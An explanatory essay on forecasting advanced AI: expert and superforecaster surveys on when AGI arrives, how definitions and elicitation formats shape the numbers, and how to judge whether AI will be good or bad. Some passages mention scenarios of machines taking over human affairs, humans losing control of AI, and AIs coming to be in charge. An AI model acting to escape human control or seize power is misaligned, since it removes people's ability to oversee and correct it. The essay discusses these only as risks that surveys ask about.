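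One forecast from the 2024 round has already proved badly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. A median date leaves an even chance of an earlier one, but this solution came about 28 years earlier, less than two years after the survey.

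### What the 2026 panel means by 2050

More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and *superforecasters*, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

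The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is narrower than HLMI because a machine that can't fold laundry or wire a house could still qualify. Unlike HLMI, it allows the machine to cost more than a person but requires it to be on sale.

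The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Asked to assume that it will happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People will quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 applies only inside the 80%. To get the plain probability, multiply the two:

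- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The remaining 20% is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. On these figures, the chance of AGI passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises at a steady rate between those years. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives a chance of about 40% by 2047.

The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. Imagine three experts. The first gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 30% chance of arriving by 2050. The second says 80% and 90%, and the third says 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives a 28.5%, 72% and 20% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 28.5%. The panel's true figure could be above or below 40%, and finding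 out which would require the individual answers.

The Institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists, not the chance that it will exist. Experts on AI have always disagreed about what counts as intelligence, so they could reach agreement years after AGI arrives, or too early, out of enthusiasm. A footnote to the Institute's summary also gives a different definition of AGI, under which a system has to beat the *best* humans at nearly all non-physical work. This definition requires a higher level of performance but is less demanding in scope, since it doesn't require the system to master every occupation.

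Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Superforecasters put the date at 2028 and the general public at 2037. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first report, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so a different set of experts could easily have produced a different headline figure.

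### A share of people reported as a probability

That 2025 report mistakenly presented a forecast about the panel's opinions as a forecast about AI. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match the "rapid" scenario for AI progress, one of three the Institute had described, along with "moderate" and "slow". But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out, the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the 23% was an expected share of people rather than the probability of the scenario.

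The share of a panel that an expert expects to say progress is rapid can differ greatly from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she believes that 80% of the panel will say progress is rapid if it is, and 20% will say so if it isn't. For her to expect a share of 23%, she must think rapid progress has a 5% chance (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23). A colleague who expects 60% to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and nobody to choose it otherwise, would expect the same share if he gave rapid progress a 38% chance. The two numbers are interchangeable only for someone who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct.

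*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the blogger titotal, adds that a footnote in the report described a third question, the probability that the panel will pick "rapid", which also differs from the probability of rapid progress. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That expert should put the chance that the panel picks "rapid" at 36%. If the report mixed up the questions, some respondents probably did too. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread it. The Institute has corrected the report's wording, but that can't establish which question respondents thought they were answering.

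The Institute asked in this roundabout way so that it could score the forecast. In 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the Institute will be able to count how many panelists said it was. It also replied that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepts that one bad question out of eighteen doesn't invalidate the rest. As a simple fix, he proposes asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, and asking separately what they think the panel will say.

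The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of this because it asks for a probability. But that probability is about the panel, and the Institute's summary returns to the shorter description under a heading that says most experts expect AGI before 2100.

### Superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives far earlier dates for different milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

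In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use two stronger milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* is, roughly, one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

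A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed Lifland and colleagues' minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then extend several trends to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. A straight line through the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028.

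The methods agree fairly well, but they rely on the same few observations of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. METR also wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's own model. They ran it as before and kept only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Before the report, even their most aggressive version had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore depends on the extreme tail of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and it gets later when they also require the histories to match a lower speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any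 would overturn the main conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also lists several things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until a system has certain abilities, until it has some effect in the physical world, until humans are out of the loop in AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. The same person could consistently give a different date for each.

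| Forecast by | Milestone | Assuming | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI: every task, physical ones included | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of labour: every occupation | No such instruction | 50% by 2116 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, for non-physical work | No such instruction | About 40% by 2050 |
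| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain part of the gap between the last rows and the panel's. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, reasonably cheap and widely acknowledged, and each condition could add a few years. The panel's figure also includes whatever chance its members give to a ban or a war, while Lifland and colleagues exclude deliberate slowdowns. But a system that beats top experts at virtually everything would be at least as able as the panel's AGI in most respects. If one arrived before 2028, most of the panel would surely have noticed by 2039, yet its experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. The two groups therefore disagree about what will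 happen, not just about definitions. Timing may explain some of this disagreement, because the panel finished six months before METR's report changed the other group's minds.

The two groups of forecasters also differ on what follows the first milestone. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to improve AI so fast that the broader system could arrive within months. In 2023 the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. But the researchers seem to have found an explosion more plausible when it was presented as an argument than when they made forecasts. Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI takes over research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent gave this argument about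 an even chance of being broadly correct.

People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate, at least on tests. Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the next eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd, who was on the panel himself, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks about three hours long with 80% success, and it reached that level in the spring.

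Eighteen months of short-range forecasts suggest that forecasters who underestimated AI on several tests should move their later dates closer, though such a short record can't show who is right about 2050. But Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. It would be odd for them to underestimate AI's test results but judge its economic effect about correctly if one level of ability determined both.

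### One scale or many

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He rejected the picture of intelligence as a ladder that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, an ordinary person and a genius, with AI climbing past them all. He thought this picture was wrong about animals as well as machines. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not, and pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. Kelly expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, each strong in some dimensions and weak in others, because designs involve trade-offs and nothing can be best at everything.

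A milder version of the idea has since become common. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, recalls that he and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work superbly and other work terribly, in a pattern that doesn't match human ideas of what is hard. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from the models of the time. In a word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. How many kiwis does he have? The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, 190, but researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such remarks.

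The AI policy researcher Helen Toner addressed the subject in an October 2025 talk to a conference audience who leaned towards expecting very powerful AI soon. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she argues that people should expect AI's abilities to stay extremely uneven, and that this matters for what happens next. Her claim is easier to test than Kelly's because she is forecasting what AI systems will be like, while he was saying what intelligence is. Durner reports, in notes on one of her talks, that she contrasts "smooth asymptotes" with "transition turbulence", in which progress comes in thresholds and abrupt changes of phase. If progress does come that way, a single curve of AI ability that crosses the human level on some date will mislead people even if the date is roughly right.

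The results of 2026 are very jagged. In mathematics, AI's results surpass any human mathematician's best year on record. Besides the Navier–Stokes solution, Todd counts hundreds of important open problems that AI had solved by October. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

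In the same month, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%, which Anthropic reports for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. So in a month when AI settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades, the highest-scoring agent still did worse than a human professional on most freelance projects.

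An agent can score low on whole projects even if it does most of their parts well. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a client rejects the whole if any one of them is bad. An agent that gets each part right 92% of the time, independently, will succeed with about 43% of projects. Human level is also below 100%, because the test compares the agent's work with one professional's finished work, and a second professional of equal skill would sometimes fall short of it too. The score was 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025, so agents are improving quickly at whole projects, even though this ability lags behind their others.

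AI's unevenness helps explain why the timing question gets so many answers. If we listed everything people do, with the date when machines do each thing better, the earliest dates would be long past. "When will machines surpass humans?" could mean the date in the middle of the list, the date by which machines are better at 90% of it, or the last date. HLMI corresponds to the last date. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks and requires only 90% of each job, and the superhuman researcher covers the tasks in one profession. The more uneven AI is, the further apart the dates on the list are, and the more the choice of definition matters.

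People may also choose among these without noticing. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that this choice tends to match their general outlook on its abilities. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether machines are ahead, because one is impressed by the proofs and the other is unimpressed by the freelance work.

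Surpassing humans is still a meaningful idea, contrary to Kelly's claim, because two things can be compared along many dimensions without adding them up. If machines were better than people in every dimension, they would have surpassed people however the dimensions were weighted. HLMI is defined in this way. Kelly's argument does show that there may be a long period in which neither side is ahead, because each is better at some things. His point about trade-offs, which suggests that this period would never end, applies to any single design, but much less to a company that can run many different systems and send each task to the best one.

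AI systems also tend to improve at different tasks at the same time. Between late 2025 and late 2026, scores rose steeply on both FrontierMath and the freelance projects, which have little in common. Some of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Such an index would be of little use unless models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. This is a fair reason to treat general ability as real. It doesn't show that weaker abilities will soon match stronger ones, since two abilities can improve together for years without the gap between them narrowing. The kiwi problem is some evidence that particular weaknesses don't last, but Toner can reply that others replace them.

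Economists have a good reason to care about the end of the list as well as the middle. Mollick argues that even a very able AI can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at one critical step, and that outside processes such as clinical trials also limit how fast work can go. If a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI does nine of them a hundred times faster, the job still takes about an hour and five minutes, nearly all of it spent on the step that needs a person. Once AI can do the tenth step just as fast, the job takes six minutes. That last small gain in ability makes the job about eleven times faster, so AI could improve on tests for years with little effect on an economy, and then change it quickly. This would fit what Todd found in the forecasts, but so would slow adoption.

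The important threshold for safety may come well before the end of the list. The feedback loop that Lifland and colleagues describe requires AI that is better than people at AI research, a single profession whose work is largely code and experiments that a computer can run and score. A system could cross this threshold while still failing at more than half of ordinary freelance projects and being unable to wire a house. Chalmers similarly focused in 2010 on narrower abilities, such as programming, instead of intelligence in general.

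## What does it mean to ask whether AI will be good or bad?

Survey researchers usually ask whether advanced AI will be good or bad separately from when it will arrive. They ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, so people can answer whether they expect it in two years or two hundred. Respondents then assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad.

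### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the question in this form to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their paper *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also mentions a much older poll. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Their answers don't show how much good they expected, whereas the five outcomes cover both good and bad.

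Of the 549 experts Müller and Bostrom approached, 170 replied. Their mean answers, from the best outcome to the worst, were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%, so they gave the two bad outcomes a chance of about one in three. The mean for the worst outcome varied widely between groups. It was 24% among people who had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among highly cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Two-thirds of the replies came from the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Weighting the four groups equally would have lowered the overall mean from 18% to 14%.

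Later surveys kept the five outcomes but changed the wording around them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 373 AI researchers to a survey that began in 2019. Grace's surveys use the same question.

| Survey | Machines that respondents assumed | Label on the worst outcome | Chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Do most professions at least as well as a typical human | "existential catastrophe" | Mean 18% |
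| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | For most respondents: beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | "e.g., human extinction" | Median 2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | "e.g. human extinction" | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | The same | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The last column does not show a trend because its rows are not directly comparable. The machines get more capable from the first row to the third, and "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction, since Bostrom also uses it for anything that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Part of the drop from 18% to 2% comes from switching from a mean to a median. If nine people answer 2% and a tenth answers 92%, the median is 2% but the mean is 11%. The five medians from the 2019 survey (20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%) add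 up to only 75% because they may come from different people.

In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. As the table shows, the median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Grace and colleagues found that this median was also 5% in 2016, while the median for an extremely good outcome had halved since then, from 20% to 10%.

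The 5% is the median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome *if* HLMI exists. Extinction was only an example of such an outcome, though people often quote the 5% as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Grace and colleagues suspect that most respondents were thinking of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, because direct questions about those outcomes produced similar numbers.

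### Two optimists with the same average

A summary of whether a person expects AI to be good or bad overall can leave out most of what matters about their view. Suppose two researchers each fill in the five boxes, and a pollster scores the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad.

| Outcome | Score | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | +2 | 0% | 60% |
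| On balance good | +1 | 50% | 0% |
| More or less neutral | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| On balance bad | −1 | 10% | 0% |
| Extremely bad | −2 | 0% | 40% |
| Average score | | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Both are net optimists and would count towards the 68%, but the first expects AI to be something like a useful new appliance, while the second thinks there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe.

The two researchers should also want different things. If a safety programme turned every extremely good outcome into a merely good one, and every extremely bad outcome into a neutral one, the second researcher's average would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. For that researcher, the programme would be worth having even though it gives up the best futures. The first researcher's average wouldn't change, so any other drawback would be a reason to refuse.

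The average also depends on the scores, which the pollster made up. If extinction is far more than twice as bad as an "on balance bad" outcome, and scores −10, the second researcher's average falls to −2.8, turning an optimist into a pessimist even though the probabilities haven't changed. If the best outcome also scores +10, the average is +2. Zhang and colleagues summarise their own survey with an expected value, which lay between neutral and "on balance good". That is a reasonable description of the group, but it could come from a group of people like the first researcher or from a group of people like the second.

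### How large, and how good

The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale measures only the size of a technology's effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Silver's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, makes the scale logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each step up multiplies the impact.

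The expert panel that gave its AGI dates in spring 2026 also forecast where AI would be on this scale in 2040. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They separately said whether they expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive or negative. The Forecasting Research Institute published both sets of answers. The mean levels below come from people who had also answered in 2025.

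| Group | Mean level in 2040 | Expect a somewhat or very positive effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| General public | 7.25 | 42.0% |

Expecting more change from AI does not always mean expecting a better outcome. Experts expect the most change, but superforecasters, who expect slightly less, are more likely to expect it to be good. The public expects the least change and is the least positive about it.

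Because the levels are logarithmic, a group's mean level can look modest even when its members take very large effects seriously. If each level has ten times the impact of the one below, a person torn evenly between level 7 and level 9 has a mean level of 8. But the average impact that person expects is about five times that of a level 8 technology, because the level 9 case accounts for almost all of it.

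A positive overall effect is also compatible with serious harm. In the panel's next round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, even though superforecasters were also the group with the most people expecting a positive effect. A hundred billion dollars is well under 1% of what the United States produces in a year, so a technology that raised output by even a few per cent could cause several such events and still produce a net gain, at least in money.

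### Good and bad effects from the same ability

It is hard to call AI good or bad overall because the same uses can have both good and bad effects. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) discusses both kinds of effect within five areas of life. In science, AI could help researchers find treatments for disease, slow ageing or invent better ways to store energy. The paper's example of early progress is AlphaFold 2, which made a breakthrough in predicting how proteins fold. But faster progress in biology could also make it easier for people with little expertise to build a dangerous pathogen.

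Both effects come from AI's ability to speed up biological research. Whether the speed-up does more good than harm depends largely on things outside the AI system, such as who can order the materials and whether regulators keep up. Clarke and Whittlestone think that faster progress makes it harder for regulators to keep up. They describe a *pacing problem*: developers know more about a new technology than regulators do and often have more money, and by the time its harms are obvious, the technology may be expensive to change. The same AI could therefore be good for science if it speeds up research a little, but bad if it speeds it up a lot.

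AI could also make war either less or more likely. Machine translation could help countries find common ground, and AI might help them write disarmament agreements that each side can trust the other to keep. But better information about a rival helps attackers as well as negotiators. AI could make it easier to find and destroy nuclear launch sites that used to be secure, which would give a nervous government a reason to fire first. And if armies automate their decisions, a false warning could start a war that nobody chose.

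Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that a forecast of faster science "says nothing" about whether the results will be positive overall. That may be slightly too strong. Most people think the science of the past two centuries has done more good than harm, and this is some evidence about the next decades, though weak if AI makes new kinds of weapon available. Their point is still a good reason not to treat the size of the speed-up as a measure of the benefit.

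### Good for whom?

The five-outcome question treats humanity as a single recipient. Suppose ten people each have an income of 10, and AI raises their total income from 100 to 200, but one of them ends up with 119 and the others with 9 each. Two respondents who both expect this future could still give different answers. One could call it "on balance good" because total income doubled, and the other "on balance bad" because nine of the ten people are worse off.

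Researchers who expect good outcomes do seem to worry about this. In the 2023 survey, 71% of those who answered a question about particular dangers said that AI worsening inequality by benefiting certain individuals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Since 68% of respondents were net optimists, many of them must have thought that AI would be good for humanity overall but that many people might do badly out of it.

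The objection to a single verdict is stronger when the losers are a particular group. Clarke and Whittlestone mention an AI system that predicts the risk of breast cancer from mammograms more accurately than radiologists do, and facial recognition that the authorities in China have used to watch Uighurs and other minorities. Adding the benefit to cancer patients to the harm to Uighurs gives a total that doesn't describe how either group is affected. Governments still need some overall judgement to decide whether to encourage a technology, but that judgement needn't be a sum. Researchers could ask survey respondents what AI will do for the poorest tenth of the world, or for people who live under dictatorships, and report those answers beside the overall one.

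The "good for whom" problem is worst in the middle of the scale. If everyone dies, there is little need to ask how the harm was distributed, which is one reason researchers can discuss extinction as a single outcome more easily than prosperity. The panel's question is also limited to the United States. An effect that was good for Americans might come at the expense of people elsewhere, or might benefit them too.

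### Over what period, and compared with what?

The transition to a new technology can be bad even if the result is good, or the other way round. Clarke and Whittlestone note that unregulated power lines in New York caused a cluster of deaths in the late nineteenth century. Judging by the effect on the city, the case against electricity was much stronger in those years than it was fifty years later.

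The surveys ask about different stretches of time. The panel's 20 years end in 2046, before many panelists expect AGI, so their answers are partly about weaker systems. Grace and colleagues' respondents assumed that HLMI already exists and judged its long-run effect, with no end date. The 57.5% of experts and the 68% of researchers therefore aren't directly comparable. Someone who expects twenty years of medical progress followed by a loss of human control could consistently answer "positive" to the panel's question and "bad" to Grace and colleagues' question.

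Asking whether AI will be good or bad leaves open what its effects should be compared with. Suppose an index of well-being stands at 100 today and would reach 110 in twenty years without advanced AI, but only 105 with it. Life would then be better than it is today but worse than it would have been without AI. People could reasonably use either comparison to judge whether AI has been good, but those who compare the future only with the present will credit AI with progress that would have happened anyway.

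The comparison is harder still for extinction. A discussion on the website AI Snake Oil contrasts AI with an asteroid. If people are confident that they can deflect an asteroid, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but they still have to deflect it. The useful number is therefore the risk if nobody acts. For AI, that risk is zero, because if nobody acts, nobody builds the AI. According to the same discussion, forecasters seem to get round this by imagining that AI becomes more capable while safety work stands still, which is hopelessly unrealistic because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of developing products.

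As the criticism says, there is no natural "do nothing" case, but forecasters can choose a specific one, such as a world in which governments pass no further laws on AI, and estimate the risk under that condition. Without a stated condition, a low estimate could come from a forecaster who thinks AI is harmless or from one who thinks it is very dangerous but trusts people to deal with it, and the two would give opposite advice about whether to relax.

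### As judged by which values?

Even complete agreement about the facts wouldn't always settle whether AI will be good or bad. In the 2026 panel, 72.7% of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Those shares add up to 141.1%, so if the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% of them expect both changes. To judge whether the changes are good or bad overall, an expert has to decide how much problem-solving ability would make up for weaker relationships, and AI research doesn't help with that decision.

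Like the experts, most of the public (66.7%) expected people to become worse at relationships. Only 48.6% of the public expected problem-solving to improve, which may explain their less positive overall view better than a difference in values does. But the survey didn't ask anyone how they weighed relationships against problem-solving, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Values matter even more when the question is who should count. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss *digital people*, computer simulations of people that might be as conscious as we are, which AI-assisted progress in cognitive science could make possible. They write that whether a world with digital people would be better than today's is an open question that depends on "many normative and empirical assumptions". A survey question about what is good for "humanity" arguably settles part of this already, because it includes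 digital people only if the respondent considers them human. Two respondents could imagine the same future, with a few million humans and a trillion contented simulations, and rate it at opposite ends of the scale.

### One in fifty, or one in thirty million

People's estimates of the probability of extinction can depend enormously on the format in which they have to write them, even though extinction has a fairly clear meaning and so should be the easiest outcome to ask about.

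In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to human survival and spent four months trying to persuade each other (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

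The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5%. It then put the question to people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. After that, they had to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The tournament's full report gives these medians:

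| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of about eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to an average of 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance corresponds to about 270. The higher probability would justify almost any spending on prevention, but the lower one would justify very little.

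The switch from percentages to "1 in X" may not explain the whole drop, because the Institute also gave people a list of examples, which may have caused much of it. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger, who led the tournament report, describes a follow-up in which the Institute removed the least likely examples and several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or they may just have been trying to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, the "1 in 30 million" is better read as "very unlikely" than as an estimate.

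The same could be true of some percentages. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, but when pressed on whether that meant zero, she suggested something like 15%, three times the median chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 survey.

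Percentages also make very small answers awkward to give. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could answer only in steps of 1%, so a person who put an existential catastrophe at one in a million had to enter either zero or 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The "1 in X" format allows smaller answers, but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may think the second is larger, because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends giving a figure in more than one form, such as both 5% and five people out of every hundred. A survey could similarly ask for each probability in two forms, and ask respondents whose two answers disagree to choose between them.

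When Karger gave the interview, the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates may change less, since many had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But habits with numbers may affect their estimates too. In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. They could all have had good reasons to think the world is fragile, but some may just use bigger numbers for unlikely events.

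Grace and colleagues varied the wording for AI researchers. Besides the five-outcome question, they asked each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The medians were all 5% or 10%. When the question was about AI advances causing such an outcome, 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. When it was about humans causing it by failing to control AI, 51% did, even though this is only one of the ways it could happen. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the similar medians suggest that AI researchers' answers don't depend heavily on wording. These results don't show how much the answers depend on format, because none of the questions used "1 in X".

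## Can the three questions be answered separately?

The surveys that ask whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be good or bad don't specify when it will arrive, but a respondent who thinks the world will be far better prepared in 2060 than in 2030 must pick a date, or average over several, to answer. People who forecast the date must also consider whether governments will expect HLMI to be good or bad, because a government that expects a disaster may intervene and change the date.

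### Two advisers with one timeline

A small model shows how the answers depend on each other. It is close to one in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that advanced AI would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster if it arrived today, and that each year of preparation removes a fixed share, *g*, of the remaining risk. Each year there is also a 1% chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, ruins the future first. If AI arrives after *t* years, then:

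chance of a good outcome = 0.99^*t* × (1 − 0.4 × (1 − *g*)^*t*)

Two government advisers, Ruth and Sam, both expect AI to arrive in five years. They disagree only about how well preparation works. Ruth thinks it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and Sam thinks it removes 1%.

| AI arrives after | Ruth: risk from AI | Ruth: chance of a good outcome | Sam: risk from AI | Sam: chance of a good outcome |
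|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 72.6% | 38% | 58.9% |
| 10 years | 14% | 77.8% | 36% | 57.7% |
| 15 years | 8% | 78.9% | 34% | 56.4% |
| 20 years | 5% | 77.8% | 33% | 55.0% |

If the government could delay AI by ten years, from year 5 to year 15, Ruth would support the delay and Sam would oppose it, even though Sam thinks AI is more dangerous than Ruth does at every date in the table. He opposes the delay because he thinks it would reduce the danger so little. Starting from today, he expects a year of waiting to cut the risk from AI by 0.4 percentage points, from 40% to 39.6%, but the 1% chance of another disaster that year adds about 0.6 points to the total risk. Ruth expects the first year of waiting to cut the risk from AI by 4 points, while the chance of another disaster adds about as much as it does for Sam.

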